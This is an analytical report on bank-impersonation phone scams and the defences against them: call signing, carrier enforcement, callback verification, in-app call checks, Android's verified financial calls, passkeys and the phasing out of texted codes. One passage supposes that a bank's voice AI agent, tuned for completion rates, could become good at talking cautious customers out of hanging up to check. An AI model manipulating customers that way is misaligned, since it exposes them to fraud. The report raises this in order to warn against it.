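India's telecom regulator, TRAI, has told financial firms to make service and transaction calls from numbers beginning with 1600, a range reserved for them and separate from the one for telemarketing. In November 2025 it set deadlines for lenders from January to March 2026, starting with commercial banks. Learning one prefix for the whole industry is easier for customers than learning a number for each bank. Some telecoms in Africa and South Asia similarly call their customers from a single official number.

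Like a never-ask rule, a prefix loses its value if some firms make exceptions. Carriers also have to stop everyone else from displaying the prefix, because scammers can spoof it as easily as any other number.

### Where signatures get lost

STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that use internet technology. The signature and its certificates take up several kilobytes, and older telephone networks were not built to carry them. If a call crosses even one older link, the signature is lost, and the receiving carrier can't tell the call from one that was never signed.

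Wang and colleagues cite figures showing that after the US mandate, carriers signed nearly 70% of outbound internet calls, but only 15–24% of calls arrived with valid signatures. Coverage has since improved. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* show that 44.4% of calls arrived signed, with 30.1% at level A. The data come from more than a hundred carriers that use the company's products, so they may not represent the whole country. According to GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report*, 85% of traffic between the largest US carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. A bank's signature is therefore much less likely to reach customers of a small rural phone company than customers of a large carrier.

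In its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025*, TransNexus suspects that some signers deliberately route calls over old links to hide their connection to the calls. The incentive is clear, because a call that loses its signature also loses the name of the carrier that signed it.

Engineers have proposed sending the signature by a separate route while the call crosses the old network, and *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) examines this approach. Wang and colleagues object that it needs an intermediary that every carrier trusts, which would be hard to find. The FCC proposes to stop carriers from accepting unsigned calls over internet connections, which would close some gaps but not repair the old links.

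Foreign calls are harder to verify. A US carrier can sign a call when it enters the country, but it usually can't tell whether the caller may use the displayed number, so it can honestly give only a C-level attestation. *Robocalls* (2026) notes that the framework can't fully authenticate calls from abroad and that robocallers have adapted to this.

### The fake calls from Chase and Bank of America

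In July 2024, a financial institution complained to the FCC that strangers were calling its customers from what looked like the fraud-reporting number on its debit cards. Some customers lost money. Investigators traced one call to Axfone, a Czech phone company, which gave its customer's name as "Tyler Perry".

Axfone's traffic reappeared the following spring. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2026), Axfone sent 60,873 calls to US numbers through Voxbeam, a Florida carrier, between 31 March and 2 April 2025. The calls displayed more than 2,800 different US numbers, many of which belonged to Bank of America, Chase and other large banks. Axfone's account with Voxbeam had placed no calls since November 2018.

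The FCC charged Voxbeam with accepting calls from Axfone, not with a signature violation. US carriers may accept a foreign carrier's calls that display US numbers only if that carrier is listed in the Robocall Mitigation Database, where phone companies describe how they prevent illegal calls. Axfone had never been listed, and Voxbeam hadn't checked. An industry tracing group alerted Voxbeam on 2 April. Voxbeam cut Axfone off about 12 hours later and then blocked more than 200,000 further call attempts.

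To set the proposed fine, the FCC verified 2,250 of the calls and multiplied that number by its base penalty of $2,500. It then took 20% off the resulting $5,625,000 because Voxbeam had acted quickly. The proposed fine of $4.5 million, which Voxbeam may contest, comes to about $74 for each of the 60,873 calls.

Signing alone would have done little to protect the people who received these calls. Voxbeam could have truthfully marked each one C and passed it on, and a customer's phone could still have displayed Chase's number. The signature would mainly have helped investigators find the company that let the calls in. Checking the register would have stopped all the calls. A do-not-originate list could have stopped those that displayed inbound-only numbers, if the banks had listed those numbers and carriers had enforced the list.

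When the FCC chose which calls to verify, it reasoned that major US banks were unlikely to route their calls through Czechia. A gateway carrier's software could apply the same test to any foreign call that displays a bank's number, with exceptions for banks that have call centres abroad.

In August 2026 the FCC sent a notice to another gateway carrier, RGTN, over alleged illegal traffic from abroad that included robocalls posing as a financial institution, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider.

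### Carriers that sign carelessly

Wang and colleagues make the more basic criticism that a STIR/SHAKEN signature proves which carrier signed the call, but not that the carrier's claim about the caller is true.

Some carriers have given calls the highest attestation, level A, with little checking. Lingo Telecom gave it to spoofed robocalls that used an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice, relying on its customer's general promise to use only numbers it was entitled to. In comments to the FCC, the credit-reporting company TransUnion said that the ten carriers TransNexus ranked as the most prolific sources of robocalls had signed 89.4% of their calls at level A. A receiving carrier can therefore learn almost nothing from an A-level attestation by one of those ten.

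Carriers also have a financial reason to be careless. Numeracle, a company that verifies business callers, told the FCC that originating carriers earn money from the volume of traffic, whatever its quality.

Regulators reply that they can penalise careless carriers. In April 2026 the FCC proposed that carriers collect and verify each new customer's name, physical address and other details, with a penalty for every call that breaks the rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026). The May proposals would require carriers to investigate the companies that send them traffic, and would stop them from accepting a blanket promise, as Lingo did, as evidence that a customer may use a number. STI-GA can withdraw a carrier's permission to sign, and many carriers lost or gained authorisation in 2025 after FCC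 enforcement and other orders, according to its *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026).

The best evidence that enforcement could work is that a few carriers account for most of the illegal calls. ZipDX, a conference-calling company that tracks robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. The Robocall Mitigation Database listed 10,872 providers in April 2026. Removing a few dozen of the worst is feasible, but new companies can take their place, so the FCC wants to know who owns the companies. The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, would focus on blocking suspicious calls instead of displaying more information about callers.

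### A genuine number and a dishonest caller

Even if every carrier signed honestly, a scammer could use a shell company to pass the identity checks, rent a number, and call with an A-level signature. The signature would be valid because the scammer has the right to use that number. Honest signing would help by stopping the scammer from displaying the bank's number. But many customers don't know which number their bank calls from, and a scam agent can claim to be calling from a different department.

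Branded calling helps with this because the scammer also needs a convincing name, but its value depends on how well the approver vets names. If the approver rejects "Chase Bank" but accepts "Card Fraud Department", a scammer can still pose as a bank.

When carriers approve calls carelessly, the mark on the screen also makes scam calls look as if the network vouches for them. The FCC has asked whether more reliable attestations would justify banning carriers from blocking A-level calls or labelling them as spam. Honest firms would welcome the ban because carriers sometimes mislabel their calls. But if the FCC introduced it before signing improved, it would also benefit the robocallers that already receive A-level signatures.

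### Checking a number by calling it back

Wang and colleagues propose an alternative, Caller ID Verification (CIV), which tests whether the caller can receive calls at the displayed number. This automates the familiar advice to hang up and ring the bank. CIV needs no certificates and doesn't rely on the first carrier to vouch for the caller.

In the fastest version, the bank's call arrives with a marker showing that the bank supports CIV, and the customer's phone puts it on hold without ringing. The phone then calls the displayed number, with four random digits in place of its own number, and hangs up before anyone answers. This missed call delivers the digits at no charge. If the bank controls the displayed number, its system receives the digits and sends them back as keypad tones on the original call. The customer's phone compares the digits and rings, showing whether the number is verified.

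If a scammer has spoofed the number, the digits go to the real bank, and the scammer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing them. Because the check goes to the displayed number, it works even if the scammer calls from abroad through a carrier that refuses to cooperate. STIR/SHAKEN is weakest against foreign calls that show a domestic number.

The researchers built prototypes for internet phones, Android mobiles and landlines, and measured each combination 15 times during the day and 15 times at night. The fastest version added an average of 4.7 seconds to calls between internet phones. Verification added about 13 seconds between two landlines, about 20 between two mobiles, and 29 between a landline and a mobile, the slowest combination. The caller has to wait, but the customer doesn't notice the delay because the phone hasn't rung yet. Much of the delay came from restrictions on what the team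 could change. For example, the Android prototype had to play the keypad tones through its loudspeaker and listen to them through its microphone. Carriers could remove these restrictions by running CIV inside their own networks, though nobody has yet tested how fast that would be.

CIV assumes that scammers can't intercept calls, so it isn't designed to stop attackers who have taken over the bank's line. A scammer can also leave out the marker. The customer's phone will then show the call as unverified, but it will do the same for honest firms that haven't adopted CIV, so the warning means little until most firms have. Customers can avoid this problem by saving the bank's number as a contact with the marker, which forces the check every time.

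A bank with hundreds of AI agents calling from one number would also need to match each incoming challenge to the right call. The researchers suggest adding a random three-digit index to each call, enough for 999 calls at once. The bank would also have to accept incoming calls on its outbound number. The fastest version of CIV sends its challenge by displaying an invalid number, so the challenge might be blocked if carriers get better at blocking invalid numbers, as regulators plan.

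## The case for confirming a call through a second channel

Customers are often told to hang up and call the bank. This is a form of out-of-band verification, which means checking a caller through a channel separate from the call, such as the bank's app or a number the customer already has. A scam agent controls everything the customer hears on the call and can spoof the number on the screen, but it doesn't control the bank's app or who answers when the customer dials the number on their bank card.

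A signed call can lose its signature when it crosses an old telephone link, so a missing signature doesn't prove that the call is fake. Confirmation through a second channel also avoids this problem, because a bank can know whether it is phoning a given customer at a given moment. If it isn't, it can tell the customer "we are not calling you", which is much easier to act on than a missing tick.

Banks and phone makers have built several systems that confirm a call through a second channel. They differ mainly in how much the customer has to do. Some require dialing a number, opening an app or answering a prompt, and others require nothing.

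### Hanging up and dialling a known number

Calling back works because spoofing changes only what a phone displays. A scammer who spoofs the bank's number still doesn't receive calls to it, so a customer who dials that number reaches the bank. Calling back takes no app or data connection, so it works on any phone.

Westpac, one of Australia's largest banks, tells customers who are unsure about a caller to ask for a reference number, hang up and ring 132 032. With the reference number, staff can look up the case, so the customer doesn't have to explain what the first call was about. A scam agent can make up a reference number, but when the customer rings the bank, staff will find no matching case and learn that somebody is impersonating it. The danger is that the customer takes the number as proof that the call is genuine and stays on the line.

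People also need to know which number to ring. Their bank card may be in another room, and a worried person who searches the web may find a scammer's number. In the UK they can ring 159, a shared hotline launched in 2021 by Stop Scams UK, an industry group of banks, telecoms and technology companies. The caller picks their bank from a menu, and the hotline connects them. Because the number is the same for every participating bank, advertisements, police officers and relatives can all give the same advice. The hotline never phones anyone, so any call displaying 159 is fake. It helps only customers of participating banks, who may still have to queue after using the menu.

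The main drawback of calling back is the queue. If customers hung up and rang back after one in ten of Banco do Brasil's 1.5 million outbound calls a month, its staff would have 150,000 extra calls to answer. Long waits would discourage cautious customers, and a scam agent could truthfully warn people about them.

A legitimate voice AI agent could help by answering thousands of returned calls at once, looking up each reference number and continuing the conversation from the first call. Banks that already use voice AI on their inbound lines, as Commonwealth Bank does, have most of what they need to do this. Answering returned calls quickly may do more against impersonation than anything the agent could do on an outbound call, and customers would have nothing new to learn.

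### Looking in the app

Monzo's Call Status, launched in September 2023, lets customers check a caller without hanging up. According to Cavaglieri in *Monzo unveils three fraud-fighting tools*, customers open the app, tap the profile in the top left corner and go to the "Privacy & Security" settings. The screen there shows whether a Monzo employee is currently on a call with them.

*Battling Impersonation Scams* (Burner, 2024) describes how Monzo linked its customer-service phone system to its app, so that details of each call reach the app during the call. Its engineers could do this because Monzo had built both systems itself. A bank that rents its call-centre software from one supplier and its app from another would first have to build that link.

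If Monzo isn't on the line, the app displays an instruction to hang up and an option to start a scam report. If the phone is offline, the app can't check, and Monzo advises the customer not to speak to anyone claiming to be from the bank until the connection returns. This is a sensible default because it treats being unable to check as a reason to end the call. Customers will be unable to check more often than one might expect, since most phones on a 2G network can't use mobile data during a voice call.

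Monzo told Burner that customers report suspected fraud through Call Status about 700 times a month on average. Cavaglieri, writing before October 2024, said customers had reported more than 4,000 fraud attempts through it that year. The two figures are consistent, since 700 reports a month would pass 4,000 in just under six months.

The reports come from people who remembered the feature during a suspicious call, found it in the settings and then reported the caller. The count may leave out customers who checked and simply hung up, and it certainly leaves out those who never thought of checking. The reports also don't show how many people the feature saved from losing money, because anyone who looks for the screen already has doubts. Priyesh Patel, an engineer on Monzo's security team, told Burner that the bank wanted to make Call Status more visible and easier to find during a call.

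Unlike the more elaborate systems, Call Status requires the customer only to read the screen, not approve anything, so it is compatible with Monzo's promise never to ask customers to accept a notification during a call.

### Answering a prompt from the bank

Commonwealth Bank's CallerCheck lets customers confirm a call through the CommBank app while they are still on the phone. CommBank's *What is CallerCheck?* tells people who receive a call from the bank to ask the caller to use it. The employee then sends a notification through the app. The customer taps it, logs in, opens a message about the call and chooses "Yes, I want to continue", and the bank confirms that the check is complete. This also works when the customer is on a landline, because the prompt goes to the app. CallerCheck covers calls from the bank's retail and business teams and from CommSec, its share-trading arm.

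The message in the bank's app gives the customer evidence that the bank is on the line, and the customer's login gives the bank evidence that it is speaking to the right person. The bank therefore has less need to ask security questions.

Confirming a call through a second channel also reduces the need for spoken codes. Bankwest, which belongs to Commonwealth Bank, promises in *Verify calls securely with CallerCheck* that it will never ask for an SMS code over the phone to verify itself or the customer. A similar in-app prompt would let firms such as T-Mobile and BECU stop asking inbound callers to read out codes, at least when the caller has the app.

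CallerCheck can also expose a criminal who rings the bank and poses as a customer, because the real customer then receives a prompt without being on a call. CommBank tells these customers to choose "No". If they do, it locks their access to the app and online banking and puts them in touch with its fraud team. Some customers will lock themselves out by pressing the wrong button, but the lock protects the account if the criminal already has the password.

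CommBank says CallerCheck was used 3.8 million times between July 2023 and June 2024. This total is hard to compare with Monzo's 700 reports a month because it counts completed checks, including checks on people who rang the bank themselves. Many of these checks were probably routine identification, unrelated to scams.

Customers' scam losses at the bank halved in the same year. CommBank (2025) later reported that losses had fallen 76% between their peak in the first half of the 2023 financial year and the second half of the 2025 financial year. But the bank also introduced other protections over this period, including NameCheck, which warns people when the name they enter doesn't seem to match the account they are paying. The fall in losses is therefore consistent with CallerCheck helping, but doesn't show how much it contributed.

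CallerCheck usually shows the customer nothing during a scam call, so the customer has to notice that the prompt is missing. Telling people to ask for the prompt is a good way around this, because the caller then has to produce one or make an excuse. Some excuses are plausible, though, because real employees use the standard identification questions when a customer doesn't have a recent version of the app, and the feature isn't available in the bank's separate apps for large businesses and share trading. Bankwest's customers must also have push notifications turned on.

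CallerCheck also conflicts with the broadest kind of never-ask rule. A bank can't promise that it will never ask customers to approve anything on a call and then ask them to tap "Yes" in a message. It could promise to ask them to confirm only the call itself, never a payment or a login, but a frightened customer would have to read the message closely to apply that rule. Even a genuine prompt may be misleading, since the Australian Federal Police and Commonwealth Bank have found scammers phoning the victim and the bank at the same time to get past authentication, according to Cyber Daily's *Scammers now imitate hold music and more in evolving tactics* (2026).

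### Taking the call inside the app

With Westpac's SafeCall, customers don't need to ask for a check, because the call arrives through the bank's app. Westpac announced it in 2024 with Optus, an Australian telecom company. The screen shows the bank's branding, a mark showing that Optus has verified the call, and the reason for the call, such as "Home Loan Team". According to iTnews' *Westpac brings in-app calling to mobile banking customers*, the bank can also identify customers more easily once they log in to accept the call. Customers of any carrier can receive these calls if they have an Australian mobile number.

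If the customer doesn't answer a SafeCall within 15 seconds, it becomes a regular phone call. Westpac uses SafeCall to call customers about fraud, home loans and merchant banking (its payment services for shops), and warns that they may still receive other calls outside the app.

These choices are understandable, because a fraud team that could reach customers only through the app would miss anyone with a poor data connection. But they mean that an ordinary call may well be from Westpac, so a scam agent can make one and lose little credibility. Even customers who learn that a call inside the app is genuine can't infer that a call outside it is fake.

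A bank could give up after 15 seconds and leave a message in the app asking the customer to ring back. It could then promise never to call anyone outside the app, a short rule that is easy to test. Some customers would see the message late. The delay would do little harm if the bank had already put a suspicious payment on hold, but it would be more serious if a thief was using a stolen card in shops. Customers without the app would need a different arrangement, and the bank would have to tell them so without giving scammers an exception to exploit.

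### Letting the phone check by itself

Customers don't have to do anything to use Android's verified financial calls if they have Android 11 or later and are signed in to their bank's app. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) announced the service with three banks, Revolut, Itaú and Nubank.

Google's pages for app developers show how the phone, the app and the bank exchange information. The main one, Google's *AbstractBankCallVerificationService*, describes the function that a bank has to add to its app. Suppose that a scam agent rings a customer and displays the bank's number:

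1. The call reaches the phone. Google Play services, background software that runs on most Android phones, recognises the number as one that the bank has registered.
2. It passes the displayed number to the bank's app, together with an identifier for this check and, where it can determine them, the last digits of the phone's own number.
3. The app contacts the bank's servers to find out whether the bank is calling this customer.
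4. The servers have no record of a call, so the app returns the verdict "not legitimate".
5. The phone ends the call and shows a notification that it has blocked a potentially fraudulent call.

If the bank's own agent had been calling, the servers would have found a matching record and the phone would have let the call continue. The scam agent takes no part in this exchange, so nothing it says can change the result, however convincing its voice or story.

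Calls are harder to handle when the app can't find out whether they are genuine. Google's public help page, *Protect yourself from likely scam calls*, says the phone ends any call that the bank "can't confirm" as genuine. Google's technical pages suggest that it ends fewer calls. *CallVerificationVerdict* includes an "inconclusive" verdict for apps that tried to check and failed. *CallVerificationEvent* ties the automatic hang-up to a "not legitimate" verdict and lists an app that took too long to respond as a separate event, so calls that the app can't verify either way probably get through.

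This design makes sense because otherwise a fault in the bank's servers would cut off all its genuine calls. But customers can't assume that a call has passed the check just because it continues. The phone doesn't show which calls have passed, and a scam agent can tell the customer that Android would have ended the call if it were fake.

The check also depends on the displayed number. If a caller claims to be from Revolut but displays an unknown mobile number, Google Play services finds no match and doesn't consult the app. The service therefore protects against scammers who fake the bank's number, but not against those who only use its name.

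With Verified Calls, an earlier Google product, a firm sent Google its own number, the customer's number and the reason for the call before dialling, according to UC Today. The Google Phone app marked the incoming call as verified if these details matched. The new system instead removes bad calls, which should help customers who have never heard of it. It also lets the bank keep its own call records instead of sending each one to Google in advance.

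The older product required Google's phone app. Android Authority's *Google's building a better way for Android to protect more of you* (2026), published before the new system launched, reported that the system would run in the operating system and so work with other phone apps. It also noted that the protection requires the bank's app to be installed, which leaves out people who bank through a web browser.

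Google has since applied the same principle to calls between private individuals. *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) describes a feature in which the caller's phone sends a silent confirmation to the phone it is ringing. If the confirmation doesn't arrive, the receiving phone contacts the device that the displayed number really belongs to, and warns the user only if that device isn't making a call. This second check reduces false warnings.

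### Inbound-only numbers and the blocked calls in Brazil

The phone can skip most of this exchange for numbers that the bank has designated as inbound-only, which it never calls from. The phone ends any incoming call that displays one of these numbers, without checking whether the bank's call centre is making a call.

Carriers are already supposed to use do-not-originate lists to block calls that appear to come from numbers a bank never calls from, but they miss some. A check on the handset catches calls that get through, including those from foreign carriers that ignore the list. To use either method, a bank must know what each of its numbers does, which can be a large job. Westpac, for example, has put 94,000 of its numbers on a do-not-originate list.

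Banco do Brasil's block on 4004-0001 stopped more than 77,000 calls in its first week, the best available evidence that scammers use these numbers heavily. The bank has more than 80 million customers (Feitoza, 2026, *Golpe que usa telefone do BB leva a bloqueio*), so that is roughly one call for every thousand customers. By October 2026, Google was working with several banks on verified financial calls, and *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Banco do Brasil praising the results.

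It is tempting to treat this as 77,000 thefts prevented, but the number of thefts depends on three things that the count doesn't include:

thefts prevented = blocked calls × share that people would have answered × share of answered calls that would have ended in theft × share of those victims whom criminals did not reach in some other way

Suppose customers would have answered half the blocked calls, and criminals later reached half of the would-be victims from a different number. The block then prevented about 19 thefts that week if one answered call in a thousand ends in theft, or about 190 if one in a hundred does. These inputs are guesses, but the tenfold difference shows that the number of blocked calls is a poor guide to how much money was saved. It is also not the number of people protected, because an automated dialler may have rung the same phone several times.

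Later counts will be hard to interpret too. If the weekly figure falls to 5,000, scammers may have given up or switched to another number. An obvious candidate is 0800-729-0001, which Máximo lists as the bank's line for customers outside the big cities. The announced block covers only 4004-0001. The bank could easily extend the block to the second line if that line never makes calls either.

Banco do Brasil could measure the effect on losses, however, because the block works only on Android. It could compare the change in losses to fake bank calls among its Android customers with the change among its iPhone customers over the same months. Comparing changes instead of amounts would help because iPhone owners may be richer and so have more to lose. The comparison would understate the benefit if the block made spoofing the number so unprofitable that criminals stopped calling iPhones as well.

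### What the bank's own calling system must do

Call Status and verified financial calls both depend on knowing whether the bank is on the phone to the customer at that moment. A wrong "yes" lets a scam agent through, while a wrong "no" makes the phone hang up on the bank's real agent or the app tell the customer to report that agent as a criminal. The bank therefore needs a complete register of its calls that is up to date to the second.

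Ado-Tech's *Secure Call Verification*, the documentation for a commercial product, describes a simple register of outbound calls. The call centre reports each call to a server with the customer's phone number and user ID, and can add the reason for the call, the team and the agent. The bank's app then queries the server and displays the result.

Android starts its check as soon as the call arrives, so a record that reaches the server a few seconds late is no use. The calling system should write the record, wait for the server to confirm it and only then dial. If no confirmation comes, it shouldn't dial. A bank that has put the suspicious payment on hold can delay the call.

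The system must also close each record when the call ends and create a new one for every redial. Suppose a bank phones a customer once a month for five minutes. If the record stays open only during the call, a scam call at a random moment has about a 1 in 8,600 chance of falling while it is open. If the record stays open for 24 hours, the chance rises to about 1 in 30. A scammer who triggers a genuine fraud alert and rings the victim shortly afterwards would have far better odds than a random caller, which is another reason to close records promptly.

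#### Outside contractors

Making the register complete is harder than making it fast, because so many people phone customers on a bank's behalf. Banco do Brasil's branches, business offices, complaints service and call centres all use 4003-3001, according to Máximo. Many lenders also hire outside companies to collect debts or sell products, and these are among the firms adopting voice AI fastest. If a collection company's agent dials from its own system, the lender's register won't contain the call, and a customer who checks the app will read that the caller is an impostor. When the customer later learns that the caller and the debt were both real, they will have good reason to ignore the app's next warning.

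In the safest arrangement, contractors can't dial customers directly. The contractor's agent sends a request to the bank's calling system, which checks that the contractor may phone this customer, writes the record and places the call. The bank can put this rule in the contract, but a technical restriction is better because a contractor that is behind on its targets can't get around it.

A bank that can't include every team at once can start with its voice AI agent. Android checks only the numbers that the bank has registered, so the bank could give the agent its own number and register that one first. The agent is easier to include than a branch manager with a desk phone, because software places all its calls and can write a record every time. For numbers that unregistered staff still use, the bank's app should return "inconclusive" when it finds no record, because "not legitimate" would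 cut off calls from the bank's own employees.

#### Hang-ups

With out-of-band verification, a legitimate agent must also accept that many of its calls will end abruptly. A customer who hangs up to ring the number on their card is following the bank's advice, so the agent should say that this is fine and end the call without trying to persuade them to stay. It should save a note so that whoever answers when the customer calls back can continue, and it should not ring again a minute later, since scammers commonly use repeated calls to apply pressure.

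Commercial incentives work against letting customers hang up and ring back. Call centres often measure how many calls reach their goal, and a contractor that earns a fee for each completed call loses money when people hang up. Voice AI could make this worse, because engineers who adjust an agent's instructions to raise its completion rate may unintentionally produce one that is very good at talking cautious people out of checking. A bank should count a hang-up followed by a returned call as a success, and test the agent on simulated customers who say they want to ring back.

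The bank should also look into hang-ups the customer didn't choose. Google's service notifies the bank's app whenever it ends a call after a "not legitimate" verdict or stops waiting for an answer. The bank can compare these notices with its telephone records to find genuine calls that Android cut off and trace the team or contractor whose calls were missing from the register.

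## The case for protecting customers who are fooled

Android's verified financial calls feature protects customers even if they have never heard of it. Some security researchers want much more of the defence to work that way. They expect a convincing caller to fool some customers whatever the bank has taught them, so they would design logins and payments to limit the damage.

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, gives an economic reason for not relying on customers. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, rejects the usual explanation that people ignore security advice because they are lazy or don't understand the danger. He argues that following it usually costs them more than it saves. Advice is worth following only if:

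cost of following the advice < Δp × H

Here Δp is the reduction in a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim, and H is the harm to each victim. Everyone bears the cost, but the benefit goes only to the few people who would otherwise have become victims.

Herley estimates that phishing websites catch 0.37% of users a year. If each victim spends 10 hours recovering, the average user loses about 2.2 minutes a year. Checking web addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, about 164 times the loss it is meant to prevent.

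Hanging up and ringing back does badly on this test if customers do it after every genuine call. A never-ask rule does better because it takes customers almost no effort until a caller makes a forbidden request. Herley would probably accept such a rule, since he thinks much security advice is beneficial in itself. He wants firms to drop outdated advice, rank what remains and aim it at the people most at risk.

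Herley counts victims' time but almost no money, because he found that US banks refunded nearly all unauthorised transfers. Victims of authorised payment fraud can lose their savings, which changes the result. If the same 0.37% of people each lost $5,000 in a year, the average loss would be $18.50 per person. At Herley's value of $14.50 an hour for people's time, ten minutes a year spent on advice is worth $2.42. The advice would break even if it prevented about 13% of cases.

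Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson, who both studied payment security at Cambridge, doubt that banks reliably cover customers' losses. In *Security Protocols and Evidence*, they write that a bank deciding what to spend on preventing fraud weighs the cost of the system, the inconvenience to customers and the embarrassment of admitting that it needs better security. They expect the bank to decide well only while it pays for its own mistakes. A bank that can blame customers for sharing a code has less reason to stop relying on codes.

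This complaint dates from the early days of internet banking, when *Electronic Commerce*, a paper on who bears the risk of online fraud, called the banks' approach unfair to customers. In *Are Payment Card Contracts Unfair?* (2016), Murdoch, Anderson and six colleagues ask regulators to let banks pass on fraud losses only if customers can use the security "without undue effort" in normal life. The post appeared on Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London. An OTP arguably fails that standard, because customers have to use it safely even when a phone call alarms them.

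### Logins with nothing to read out

A caller can't get a customer to read out a login secret that the customer can't see. Passkeys come closest to a login without visible secrets. They use the same kind of digital signature as signed phone calls, but the customer's phone holds the private key and the bank holds the public one. At each login, the bank's server sends a random number. The phone checks which website or app sent the request, has the customer unlock the key with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and signs the number.

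This defeats the relay attack, because the bank's real website requires a signature that only the customer's device can produce. The customer never sees the signature, so the caller has nothing to request. If the criminal instead sends the customer to a copy of the bank's website, the phone finds no key for that address and the login fails. Corbado, which sells passkey software, cites this check as a reason to use passkeys. The check spares customers from having to read web addresses, which Herley found so costly.

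Passkey protection is weakest when a customer gets a new phone. Some passkeys stay on one device and others sync through the customer's Apple or Google account, but either way the bank needs a procedure for customers who lose access. If that procedure relies on a texted code, a scam agent will claim that the customer's login has expired and ask for the code.

With in-app approval, the bank sends the details of a payment or login to its app on a phone already linked to the customer, who reads them and confirms with a fingerprint or face scan. Husain's *UAE banking explained* describes this process for online card payments. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Banks Phase Out OTPs Amid Fraud Surge*, Raheel Ahmed, the chief executive of RAKBank, says banks are moving away from texted codes because many scams trick customers into sharing them. In-app approval has no code to share,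 but a criminal can still start a payment and talk the customer into approving it, as Barclays and Lloyds already warn. A passkey is harder to misuse in this way because it normally works only for a login on the customer's own device.

Some firms still use one-time codes but show them in an app instead of texting them. GCash, a Philippine mobile wallet, began replacing texted codes with in-app codes in June 2026, according to *GCash to launch in-app OTPs starting June 22 to combat scams* (Tabios, 2026). *No more OTPs* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Commercial Bank of Dubai also offers an "in-app one-time secure code". In-app codes help against criminals who intercept text messages or take over a phone number. But if the customer has to copy the code from one screen to another, a caller can still ask the customer to read it out.

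### Regulators and the texted code

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest. Its central bank began phasing out texted codes in July 2025 and required banks to stop sending codes by text or email by the end of March 2026. In October 2026, banks suspended app access for customers who hadn't completed face and iris verification (Al-Minshawi, 2026, *UAE banks drop SMS OTPs and switch to biometric verification*).

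The change has inconvenienced honest customers. A week later, Al-Minshawi (2026), in the Arabic-language *متعاملون*, reported complaints about repeated faults during biometric registration. Some customers temporarily couldn't make transfers, pay bills or reach basic banking services. A bank that moves everything into one app should keep a second route open, such as a branch visit, and test it before the deadline.

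Codes can also remain in use in less obvious places. In September 2026, *متعاملو بنوك يشكون تحميلهم خسائر احتيال عبر «محافظ رقمية»* (Al-Minshawi, 2026) reported complaints from customers of UAE banks that strangers had used a verification code to add their cards to digital wallets on other phones, and had then made a run of purchases. Some of these thefts may predate the March deadline, but they show why a bank has to list every action that a code can authorise, including adding a card to a wallet, before it tells customers that it no longer uses codes.

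The Philippine central bank has drawn up part of such a list. In Circular 1213, it tells banks to limit login methods that customers can share or criminals can intercept, according to Commsrisk's *Philippines to Phase Out SMS OTPs for Bank Transactions*. From 25 June 2026, banks and wallet operators that process more than 75 million pesos of online transactions a month had to replace texted and emailed codes for high-risk actions. These actions are opening digital access, paying third parties, sending online remittances, paying by card, and changing login details or registered devices, according to Daily Tribune's *BSP* (2026). The list covers the new-phone problem as well as ordinary payments.

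Philippine banks may still text codes for low-risk actions, such as checking a balance or paying a recipient the customer has already registered. A criminal gains much less from these codes. But knowing a customer's balance can help a scammer tell a convincing story, and callers will keep asking for codes as long as customers receive them.

India has chosen not to withdraw the texted code. The Reserve Bank of India's *RBI issues Directions on Framework on Authentication Mechanisms for Digital Payment Transactions* (2025) encourages new authentication methods and lets banks add checks to riskier payments, but does not require them to abandon one-time passwords. The central bank set an April 2026 deadline for compliance.

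### Thieves who no longer need the login

India also provides the best evidence for the main objection to these measures, which is that criminals will stop stealing logins and instead persuade customers to make the payment themselves. The Reserve Bank of India's discussion paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) calls account takeover "now negligible", credits the banks' own security measures for the decline, and says that most fraud now consists of payments authorised by the victim. Reported digital payment fraud nevertheless rose from 260,000 cases in 2021 to 2.8 million in 2025, and losses rose from about 5.5 billion rupees to 229 billion.

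Some of that increase comes from digital payments, whose number has risen by about 53% a year over the past decade. But reported fraud grew by about 80% a year between 2021 and 2025, so more payments can't fully explain it. More victims may also have learned where to report fraud. The figures therefore show only that securing logins did not bring total losses down, not that criminals who once stole logins switched methods.

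India reached this point while still using texted codes. Whether this means that removing them is unnecessary depends on how banks classify thefts in which the victim read out a code. If banks count these thefts as authorised because the victim supplied the code, they will record almost no account takeovers even while scammers keep tricking people into reading out codes.

Passkeys are still worth having because they prevent a kind of theft that needs only a few seconds of carelessness. Persuading someone to make a transfer usually takes longer, and the bank has a payment it can examine.

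### Calls the customer didn't arrange

A firm can also stop making calls it hasn't arranged with the customer. If a payment looked suspicious, the firm would hold it and leave a message in its app. The customer could reject the payment there or tap a button to speak to the voice AI agent. This is a design proposal that goes further than Westpac's SafeCall, which still falls back to ordinary phone calls.

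The fewer real calls a bank makes, the more likely it is that a call claiming to come from the bank is a scam. In the earlier example, 50 of every 1,000 such calls were scams, so trusting the caller was usually right. If the bank cut its 950 real calls by 90%, the chance that a call was a scam would rise to only 34%. With a 99% cut, it would be 84%. If the bank stopped calling completely, every such call would be fake. Most of the benefit therefore comes from removing the last few calls, which some department is likely to consider essential.

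Customers must still know that the bank has stopped calling, so this measure does less for a person who is already fooled than a passkey does.

Voice AI makes the change easier, because the customer can talk to the agent inside the app as soon as they ask to. If the customer prefers an ordinary phone call, the agent should ring within a minute or so. The request should expire after that, so that a scammer who happens to ring in the evening doesn't benefit from a request made in the morning.

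Banks could text customers who don't have the app to say that a payment is on hold and ask them to ring the number on their card. The text should contain no link or phone number, so that a scammer who copied it word for word would only send people to the real bank.

Ending all calls to customers would mainly hurt sales and debt collection. Borrowers who are behind on payments may avoid opening a message. A bank could start by ending only fraud-alert calls, which scammers imitate most closely. It could then promise never to phone about a suspicious payment, though not that every call in its name is fake.

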